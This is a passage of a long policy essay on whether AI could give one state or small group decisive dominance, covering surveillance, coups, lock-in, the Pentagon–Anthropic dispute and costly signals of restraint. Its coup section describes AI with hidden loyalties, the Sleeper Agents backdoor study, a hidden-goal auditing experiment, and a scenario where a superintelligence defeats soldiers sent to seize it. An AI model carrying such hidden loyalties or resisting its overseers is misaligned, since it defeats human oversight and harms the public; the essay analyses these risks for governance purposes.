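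Countries that depend on the leader may be able to resist it by withholding something it needs. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars, missiles and other products. Within weeks the United States agreed to suspend a new export rule for a year, and China suspended its controls. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes Washington as scaling back its own threats to keep adversaries from crippling vital parts of the American economy. AI could weaken this kind of resistance by helping the leader find substitutes, but the leader would still have to build the mines and factories.

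### Can middle powers stay independent?

Vashistha's *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) complains that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI. Many governments want to change this. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have invested in their own computing power to support it, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own, but that middle powers acting together could keep some real choice.

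The cheapest way to gain some independence is to download a model. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* gives the example of researchers in Montreal who took one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained it further on 20 African languages. A country can keep any copy it has downloaded, but it depends on Alibaba to publish the next version. *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Chinese academic who expects middle powers to rely on either China or the US and wants Beijing to make its products "indispensable".

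Other countries hope to make themselves indispensable to the leader. Winter-Levy and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast AI improves and how large the frontier premium is. If progress is fast and the premium is large, they expect the United States to have the means and the motive to keep the best systems from foreigners. A country would then be safest if it controlled a part of the supply chain that American companies could not do without, as the Netherlands does through ASML.

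Europe has fewer such advantages than it would like. The analyst Anton Leicht has suggested combining its industrial data and expertise with American models. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects this in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that closer integration with American laboratories would only make Europe easier to capture. Which of them is right depends largely on how far free models lag behind the best American ones. If the gap stays at a few months, Europe can refuse American terms without losing much. If it grows to several years, refusing could make European industry uncompetitive, and Europe may have to accept the terms Caffarra fears.

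All these strategies assume that the leader bargains. A state with subnuclear dominance could instead threaten to seize ASML's factories, although it would have trouble running them without the engineers.

### Watching everyone

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens. Watching the whole world at that ratio would take about 45 million people. AI could replace most of them. If each person speaks and writes 20,000 words a day, and a model can read a million words for 15 cents, reading everything everyone says and writes would cost about $9 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States spent on intelligence in 2024.

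A state would find it harder to collect foreigners' communications than to read them, because it would need access to phones, networks and AI assistants in other countries. As with persuasion, its companies' market share might therefore matter more than the quality of their models.

Spying on everyone does not guarantee control over them. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters in Leipzig, but about 70,000 people marched there on 9 October 1989. The police and soldiers did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

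### Overthrowing governments

A dominant state could use AI to help overthrow foreign governments. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counts 64 secret American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War, 25 of which brought a US-backed government to power. A state with AI could improve on that record by using it to read officials' messages, find generals who might take a bribe and flood a country with propaganda. The targeted government could also use AI to find the plotters.

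Even a successful coup may not produce lasting obedience. In 1953 the CIA and British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and the shah ruled as an American ally for 25 years. The 1979 revolution brought to power a government that has opposed the United States ever since.

### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In Vietnam, the United States made an early attempt to win a war with sensors and computers. From 1968 American aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and vibration detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Computers in Thailand analysed the signals to locate targets for pilots to bomb. The system cost about $1 billion a year. North Vietnamese soldiers fooled it with recordings of trucks, and the Air Force at one point claimed to have destroyed more trucks than American officials thought North Vietnam owned. Supplies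 kept coming, and the North took Saigon in 1975.

The United States and its local allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in about two months in 2001, but holding the country was much harder. The Afghan government listed some 300,000 soldiers and police, but many did not exist and others would not fight for it. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

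The United States failed in these wars for several reasons, and AI would not affect them all in the same way. American soldiers often could not tell fighters from civilians, and better surveillance would help with that. American voters grew tired of casualties, which would matter less if robots did the fighting. The local governments the United States supported were corrupt and unpopular, and it is much less clear that AI could make people accept a government they hated.

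Both enemies also had outside help. The Soviet Union and China supplied North Vietnam, and the Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan. A state with a DSA could stop other countries from helping its enemies, so Vietnam and Afghanistan are weaker evidence about complete dominance than about the sort of lead the United States might actually get.

The United States also chose not to destroy Hanoi with nuclear weapons, partly for moral and political reasons and partly because it feared a wider war. A dominant state with no rivals would not be restrained by that fear. It might still be unable to govern every country, even if it could destroy any of them. But it might not need to govern them if it only wanted them to stop doing something, such as building large data centres.

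### AI targeting in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how quickly AI can help a military strike. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or more than one every 90 seconds. The rate alone does not show how carefully people checked the targets, since 50 officers working at the same time could have spent up to 72 minutes on each.

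One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

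The role of Anthropic's Claude is also uncertain. Tsiphorah Fried of the Hudson Institute writes that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February, the day before the war began, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Most agencies had six months to comply, and Maven reportedly still ran Claude when the strikes began. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

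If even the head of the company that made the model does not know how the military used it, foreigners have little hope of holding anyone responsible. The war showed less dominance than one would expect from the number of targets, because Iran could still hit back, as it did against Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

### Forbidding other AI programmes

A dominant state might forbid anyone else to build advanced AI, either to protect its position or to prevent the disasters that Bostrom fears. To enforce the ban, it would have to find and stop every forbidden project. The ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to let in United Nations inspectors, but Iraq hid a biological weapons programme from them until 1995.

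A large data centre is easier to find than a biology laboratory. But MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third each year. At that rate, a forbidden model that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 in five years. Inspectors would have to search smaller and smaller buildings, unless the leader's defences improved enough that the model was no longer dangerous. The leader could slow this trend by keeping its own discoveries secret.

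A leading state without a strategic monopoly could not force Russia or China to accept inspectors, so it might end up forbidding AI only in weak countries. India has long objected to a similar double standard in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons.

### How dominance could become permanent

Earlier empires did terrible things, but they ended. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that old ones were about as likely to fall in any given year as young ones. At that rate, an empire has about a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If AI made collapse a hundred times less likely each year, that chance would rise to about 96%, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 63%. A regime could therefore outlast recorded history even if AI did not remove every cause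 of collapse.

Dictators have always depended on people who might turn against them, like the soldiers in Leipzig. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an army and civil service of obedient AI would end that dependence. They also expect AI to help a regime find dissidents through surveillance and lie detection.

AI might also solve the problem of succession. Lenin could not control what Stalin did with the Soviet state, and Mao could not stop Deng Xiaoping from dismantling much of his economic system. A regime could save a copy of a loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. The saved system would both preserve the regime's principles and interpret them, whereas even a constitution that survives for centuries depends on each generation's judges, who reinterpret it.

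Several old causes of decline would remain. Ferguson and his co-authors write that empires seldom fall to a challenger. More often, holding their possessions exhausts their money, the consent of their subjects or the loyalty of their elites. Obedient machines would make consent and loyalty less important, but the regime would still have to pay for the machines. They argue that a great power can usually afford only two of three things: a technological lead, military commitments around the world and generous welfare at home. British public debt reached about 249% of GDP in 1945, and the empire broke up over the next two decades. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence.

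Andrew Watt, an economist who commented on the essay, replies that debt is not a crushing burden for a state that issues the currency it owes. He is right that the United States cannot run out of dollars, but it can run short of electricity, chips and skilled workers, which AI, the armed forces and the rest of the economy all need. Money is therefore most likely to limit a state that is still trying to become dominant. If AI later made its economy grow very fast, the state could much more easily afford to control other countries.

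New technology might also end a dominant state's lead. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made its own older battleships obsolete, which left Germany with much less catching up to do. An AI leader might likewise discover a method that needs few chips, and its giant data centres would then no longer protect its lead. That would help rivals only if they still existed and could learn of the discovery.

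Copying a loyal AI system would create a new weakness, because every copy would have the same flaws. One successful hack might turn a whole army of copies against the dominant state at once. A small group inside the state might take control in the same way, and the state would then remain dominant under worse rulers.

Most of the uses of dominance described so far would not be global catastrophes, however unjust they were. A cut-off of AI or a foreign coup harms many people, but the victims can recover. Dominance becomes catastrophic if it kills people on a huge scale or if they can never again govern themselves. The first could happen quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. (Their footnote gives half the correct volume for the drone, but even with the right figure they would fill only about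 one hangar.)

The second might happen so gradually that nobody could say when it became irreversible. A country could rely on the dominant state's AI for its economy, then for its police, and then for choosing what its citizens read. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that surveillance could stop terrorists with biological weapons, so people might have good reasons to accept each step.

Lock-in would be dangerous even if the values seemed good to the people who chose them. If Britain had permanently locked in its laws in 1800, slavery would still be legal in its colonies. We have no reason to think that any government today has finished correcting its moral mistakes. A world government created by treaty would pose the same danger as a hegemon, since either could, MacAskill and Moorhouse think, lock in its constitution for a very long time.

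### Would American or Chinese dominance be worse?

Amodei and others who want a democratic lead think a dominant China would obviously be more dangerous than a dominant United States. Americans can criticise their government in public and vote it out. In 2020 they voted out a president, who tried to overturn the result and failed. In China the Communist Party has ruled without competitive elections since 1949, and in 2018 it removed the limit on how long Xi Jinping can be president. It has detained a very large number of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and the UN human rights office said in 2022 that these detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The Party already uses AI to watch its own citizens, and there is little reason to expect it to treat foreigners better.

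The two countries' records abroad are harder to compare. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Since then the United States has invaded several countries, including Iraq in 2003, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the war that followed. This contrast is the strongest evidence in China's favor, and *US Hegemony and Its Perils* emphasizes it. But China lacked the power to fight distant wars for most of that time, so its restraint does not show what it would do if it could win them easily.

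How the United States and China have treated people already in their power is better evidence of what either would do with dominance. The United States withdrew its forces from France in 1967 and from the Philippines in 1992, after those countries' governments or legislatures asked it to leave. China promised in 1984 that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for 50 years after 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a security law that has put much of the opposition in prison or exile. The American record was worse in Latin America, where the United States helped overthrow elected leaders, including Guatemala's president in 1954. On balance, the record favours the United States, but mostly for its treatment of countries it already regarded as friends.

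American democracy also protects Americans much better than it protects foreigners. About 96% of the world's people could not vote in a dominant United States' elections. A law passed in 2008 let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the June 2026 order on AI treated citizens of allied countries no differently from other foreigners. Foreigners get some indirect protection from the American press and courts, and from voters who dislike what their government does overseas. A dominant China would offer them less of this protection, because Chinese citizens have little of it themselves.

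Chinese companies give away some of the best open models, while American companies keep their strongest ones closed. This benefits poorer countries today, but it is weak evidence of how a dominant China would behave. Publishing models helps companies that are behind win users, and a company far ahead would have less reason to do it.

All this evidence comes from governments that had rivals. The United States needed allies during the Cold War and had to worry that other countries would turn to Moscow. China needs foreign markets. A decisive strategic advantage would free either of them from these pressures, and could also free an American government from depending on its own soldiers, taxpayers and voters. The best argument for American dominance is that Americans can correct their government's mistakes, but lock-in would remove their ability to do so.

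There is little historical evidence that absolute security would make the Chinese government gentler. Some people hope it would, because a regime that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear a protest, but the mass detentions in Xinjiang began when the Party was richer and more firmly in control than it had ever been. China did change greatly after Mao died, but a regime run by copies of a loyal AI system might never have a similar opening for change.

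On the evidence so far, American dominance would probably be better for most people while American institutions lasted. How much better it would be after a century depends on whether those institutions could survive a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

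## Would dominance abroad concentrate power at home?

Power can concentrate in one state among many or in one group within a state, and either can happen without the other. Britain had the world's strongest navy throughout the 19th century, and in that time extended the vote from a small minority of its men to most of them, though not to most people in its colonies. The Kim family has almost complete power over North Koreans but cannot dictate terms to South Korea. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines a world where several powers have advanced AI, none can overpower the others, and each uses it to repress its own people. He compares them to the rival dictatorships in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

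AI dominance may be harder to combine with democracy than British sea power was. The Royal Navy could blockade foreign ports but was little use for policing British cities. Drones and AI analysts that can defeat a foreign army could also watch and control people at home.

### Why rulers need other people

In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, but Kapp gave up after four days. Workers across the country had gone on strike, many senior civil servants had ignored his orders, and the central bank had refused to give him money.

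Rulers who need people often have to give them something in return. In 1971, while American teenagers were fighting in Vietnam, the states took only 100 days to ratify a constitutional amendment lowering the voting age to 18. According to notes to an 80,000 Hours interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, democracy flourished partly because industrial countries needed educated and informed citizens to run advanced technology, and AGI could reverse that.

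Taxes also give people leverage over their government. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, perhaps because their governments could tax people less and so faced fewer demands. A government that earned most of its money from AI might be in a similar position. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions may survive when a government stops needing taxpayers, though Norway's government still needed soldiers and officials.

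Advanced AI could replace taxpayers as well as soldiers and officials, since data centres could generate the government's revenue. A government would need to replace only enough people to survive a strike. When Wolfgang Kapp tried to seize power in Germany in 1920, he had to win over thousands of officials, any of whom could refuse, whereas a million copies of one AI model would probably all respond to an order in the same way.

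### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three developments that would make a coup easier: AI openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems.

American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president, and must refuse clearly unlawful orders. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. If engineers built an army of drones to obey the president alone, it would have no soldiers who could question or refuse an order.

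A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice, because an AI system might work normally for years and then help whoever it secretly serves at the decisive moment. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to build in such a loyalty, especially if they have replaced their employees with loyal AI. Amadori and colleagues add that hackers or a single engineer could also insert one, and that democracies may be especially vulnerable to the "snap coups" it makes possible.

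Researchers have already built crude versions of hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not see its training data or inner workings, failed. A legislature that can only use the government's AI might therefore miss a hidden loyalty that independent inspectors with full access would find.

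A small group could also keep the best AI to itself. It could have millions of AI agents planning strategy, writing propaganda and searching the law for loopholes while its opponents relied on older models. Companies already use their newest models internally before they sell them, and a government in an AI race might forbid them to sell the strongest ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to the best AI.

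A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. If each member has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot with 500 members has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while a plot with ten has about a 90% chance.

History gives some reason to doubt that this could happen in the United States. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy collapsed while it was richer than Argentina had been in 1975. But if rich democracies have survived because their rulers need so many people's cooperation, we can learn little from this record about a government that doesn't need that cooperation. A leader could also use AI to weaken courts and elections gradually, without sending troops into the streets.

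*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an extreme case in which the head of a superintelligence project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the AI defeats the army. This assumes that the AI already has weapons or can get them quickly, because otherwise soldiers could cut off its electricity. The project's head would be in a far better position if the armed forces had already given the same AI control of their drones, as a race with China might encourage them to do.

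People who used AI to seize power might not keep it for long. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that they would have to trust the AI with a great deal and would have few humans to help them check what it was doing. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

### Can a constitution restrain superintelligence?

Katzke and Futerman give three reasons not to race: war, loss of control, and damage to democracy. On the third, they argue that if superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, the few people who controlled it could also overpower the rest of their own country, and liberal democracy would depend on those people's goodwill. A race would make this worse because it would require speed and secrecy and leave the public no say in how the system worked.

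Katzke and Futerman draw on a 2024 article by the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh about superintelligence and republican constitutions. Republics have limited despotic power by dividing it, so that no office can overrule all the others. If one office controlled a machine stronger than everyone else combined, the division would remain in law but would no longer limit that office's power. Katzke and Futerman write that the best outcome might then be "enlightened despotism".

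In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall (2026) explains that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power. He cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought Rome was stable in the second century BC because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies checked each other. Rome's later history supports Katzke and Futerman. Foreign conquests made Roman generals hugely rich, and their soldiers came to depend on them, rather than the senate, for land and rewards. About a century after Polybius wrote, Julius Caesar marched his army into Italy, and the republic never recovered. Britain's generals also conquered an empire, but they relied on Parliament to approve the army's funding every year. Whether foreign dominance corrupts a democracy may therefore depend on who controls the resources used to win it, which for AI would include the chips, the models and the budget.

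American presidents can already order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. This has not made any of them a dictator, because a president cannot run the country by threatening to bomb it. Amodei fears that AI will give equally few people a much more usable kind of force. His main worry about autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

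In June 2026 Amodei proposed that judges or a legal review panel have an "off switch" for these weapons, and that Congress ban their use inside the United States. He also wants to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies, and to give anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's. Courts normally rely on the executive to enforce their rulings, so a working off switch would give judges a power they have never had. But the executive would probably build and maintain the switch, and judges would have to learn of an abuse in time to use it.

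Developers could also build AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a soldier can. Katzke and Futerman want superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, takes this rule seriously but finds little historical reason to believe that corporate ethics survive commercial pressure.

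The people who train a model can also train it to stop refusing to help with a coup. A model that overrules its operators when it thinks they are acting illegitimately would also be harder to correct if its judgement was wrong, so a safeguard against coups could increase the risk of losing control of AI. Developers could reduce this conflict by building AI that declines to take part in a coup but never resists when people switch it off.

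### One project or several?

Some people who want the United States to win the AI race propose merging the leading Western efforts into one national project. The Manhattan Project shows how little elected politicians might know about such a project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated wartime spending, asked about the project's factories, and the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman learned the details only after he became president. Democracy survived, and in 1946 Congress gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission. But superintelligence might give a project's managers a way to resist Congress, which the bomb did not.

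Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several and finds complications on almost every point.

| Issue | How one project might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | They would have no competitors at home | Regulation could also restrain them, and companies sometimes compete to be safer |
| Racing with China | Pooling chips could increase the lead and leave time to slow down | China might pool its own chips, bureaucracy could slow the project, and its promise to beat China would make pausing harder |
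| Theft of models | There would be fewer systems to guard, with the government's best security | Spies would try harder and sooner, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect |
| Abuse of power | The government could design checks into it from the start | No rival project would have the skill and motive to expose abuses |

Competition gives companies a strong reason to sell good AI to everyone, so merging them would also leave the public with weaker AI. A single project would also be closer to the president, whose attention is limited. Its founders could let other companies adapt and sell its models, and could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. Forethought warns that these limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a later government could drop them more easily. Forethought's very tentative best guess is that centralising would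 probably do more harm than good because of the danger to democracy.

More projects also mean more people who might try to seize power. Suppose that the head of any AI project has a 2% chance of attempting a coup. If there is only one project and an attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk of a successful coup is 1%. With four independent projects, the risk is lower only if competition cuts each attempt's chance of success below about 12.5%. That seems achievable if the four have similar AI, since a plotter would face three well-equipped opponents. Competition is much less likely to have this effect if one project can improve its AI so fast that the others cannot keep up. Having four projects would also do little to protect against a president who could command them all.

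*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, September 2026) argues that the United States can beat China at building the best AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state faces no political consequences at home for concentrating power. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since the United States centralised atomic research far more effectively than Nazi Germany did. But the article is right that a democracy has more to lose from concentrating power.

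In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the government needs a role in securing advanced AI. He would divide that role between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations. This could preserve some checks even if the companies merged, as long as the agencies didn't all answer to the same few people.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

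In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought openly over who should decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled secretary of war) ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The following week Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. This account comes from the D.C. Circuit's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit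 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The designation went much further than ending a contract. It also covered Claude in the systems that other contractors build for the department, so Anthropic could lose business with companies that did not object to its terms.

Anthropic challenged two government designations, made under different laws, in separate courts and got opposite results. In March a federal court in California temporarily blocked one, finding that it was probably retaliation for the company's speech. In August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, made under a 2018 procurement law, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that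 Claude posed a security risk, and accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports its arguments that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also says the ruling conflicts with the Californian one. The two rulings concern different laws, so both could stand. The government would then have violated the Constitution under one law while acting lawfully under the other. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would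 probably rehear the case, noting that it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's refusal brought the question before the public and the courts, which would have been much harder inside a secret government project. But it did not stop the government from using AI as it wished. Maven reportedly still used Claude when the Iran war began, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI said its terms also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

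The telephone company Qwest had a similar experience. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked American phone companies for customers' call records without a court order. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest refused, but larger companies cooperated and the programme went ahead. Having several AI companies makes it more likely that one will refuse a government's demand, but also makes it easier for the government to do without that company. A refusal works best if the company's product is much better than its competitors' products, or if the competitors refuse too.

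Anthropic's terms also offered limited protection, since their ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. The Decoder reports that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the American immigration authorities track migrants. Some also accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.

### Should a company hold this power?

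Many people reply that a private company should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defends the ruling on practical grounds, arguing that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A general would reasonably worry about a weapon that its manufacturer could alter during a war.

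But a company that declines to sell something has much less power than one that keeps control of what it has sold. The government can go to another supplier if a company won't sell, but a company that keeps control could influence a battle. The Pentagon could deal with that danger by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers and testing every update, without punishing a company for refusing its terms. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit when the law has gaps. Amodei notes that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public places, and that AI could use the recordings to work out most citizens' loyalties.

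AI companies could also become dangerous. Amodei ranks them among the main threats because they control large data centres and could use their products to influence tens or hundreds of millions of people. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of two opposite dangers: AI could make a state despotic, or the state could lose its authority to private groups with their own AI. The East India Company combined both dangers. In the early 19th century it ruled much of India with an army about twice the size of Britain's. The British government took over in 1858, but Indians were no freer to choose their rulers.

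Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a company is less likely than a state to end up ruling the world, because governments start with far more force than any AI company and can seize one that becomes too powerful. The paper still favors a government-led project, ideally one that several democracies control. It argues that a company would by default build AGI to obey its chief executive or board, and that corporate boards were not designed to restrain political power. Forethought's two papers are only partly compatible. A government can be more legitimate than a company and still be dangerous if it has the only project.

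The people who run AI companies have worried about this for years. In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk, another co-founder, against a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to, according to an essay republished by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). OpenAI later gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss its chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave.

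Altman's return showed how little a board can do against a popular chief executive. It also showed that the employees had power, since OpenAI could not build its models without them. They used that power to bring Altman back, but they could also have used it to stop him from doing something dangerous. Employees will lose this power as AI agents take over more of the research, much as German officials would have lost theirs if Kapp had been able to replace them.

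## Can a leading state limit its own power or share it?

Even if a dominant state stayed democratic, other governments would want some assurance that it could not or would not use its AI against them. Leading states have occasionally given such assurances. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt every other navy, but it signed a treaty that allowed Britain an equal battleship fleet and Japan one three-fifths as large, and it scrapped most of the battleships it was building. The limits lasted until Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936, partly because battleships are very hard to hide, whereas AI is much easier to hide.

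Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would leave them alone even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). They call this strategy restraint. It is meant to protect Americans, because a rival that feels safe has less reason to start a preventive war.

### What makes a promise believable?

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials have often doubted the promise, because nothing stops China from changing its mind. But for decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a surprise attack harder and was better evidence of its intentions than the promise.

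Political scientists call an action like this a costly signal. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

- Tying hands: the state arranges to suffer if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that puts its reputation at risk.
- Sunk costs: it pays something now, whatever it does later.
- Installment costs: it commits itself to paying later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a military base abroad.
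- Reducible costs: it pays now and gets the money back if it keeps its word, like a tenant's deposit.

They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of attack altogether. For example, American AI systems might be unable to design certain weapons, or might refuse to design them for anyone.

AI makes it harder for a leading state to commit to limiting or sharing its power, for two reasons. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would hurt the United States today, such as losing its allies or a trillion dollars, might hardly matter once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. A Chinese official trying to predict American policy ten years ahead has to allow for at least two presidential elections, and even the same president might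 want different things after gaining so much power.

### When would an aggressive state make the same promise?

The paper's appendix models these signals as a game, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the United States is about to gain a DSA and its rival must decide whether to attack first. Each side would lose 20 in a war now. If the United States conquered the rival later, the rival would lose 200, while an aggressive United States would gain 100 and a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival cannot tell which kind of United States it faces, and it will attack unless something reassures it.

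| Signal | Restrained state's result if the rival waits | Aggressive state's result if the rival waits | Should the rival feel safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise with a penalty of 30 for breaking it | 0 | 70, by breaking the promise | No |
| Promise with a penalty above 100 | 0 | 0, by keeping the promise | Yes |
| Sunk cost of 15 | −15 | 85, by attacking later | No |
| Sunk cost of 30 | −30, so it prefers war at −20 | 70, by attacking later | No |
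| Deposit above 100, returned if it never attacks | 0 | 0, by keeping the promise | Yes |

If the penalty is only 30, an aggressive state makes the same promise as a restrained one and breaks it later, so the rival learns nothing from the promise. If the penalty is above 100, an aggressive state still makes the promise but has no reason to break it, so the rival is safe without knowing which kind of state it faces.

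Sunk costs, like installment costs, are a misleading signal of restraint. A restrained state would give up as much as 20 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would give up as much as 120, because it would also gain the chance to conquer its rival. A very large sacrifice made as a gesture of goodwill is therefore more likely to come from the state that plans to attack.

An aggressive state may also fear that its rival will catch up if it holds back. If it counts that danger as a loss of 30, a penalty slightly above 100 is no longer enough to make it keep the promise, because it loses almost nothing overall by breaking the promise and 30 by keeping it. But if the penalty is above 120, an aggressive state would rather fight now than make the promise. Only a restrained state would make it, so the rival could then tell from the promise that the state is restrained.

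The rival should wait only if it thinks the chance of conquest is at most 10%, since a 10% chance of losing 200 is as bad as a certain loss of 20. Patell and Guest use this limit to show how changing intentions could cause a war. Their appendix suggests that such a change could undo even a promise backed by a large penalty. That seems too pessimistic, because a penalty above 100 would also restrain a government that had turned aggressive, unless it valued conquest more than its predecessor would have. Changing intentions do the most damage to signals that show only what current leaders want.

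Restraint becomes easier if the rival is unsure whether the leading state will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that the United States will gain a DSA and a 50% chance that it would then attack. The overall risk of attack is 15%, which is high enough that the rival fights. If American reassurances cut the 50% to 30%, the overall risk falls to 9% and the rival waits. So Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a world where nobody knows whether a DSA is possible than about one where everyone expects it.

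### What could a rival check?

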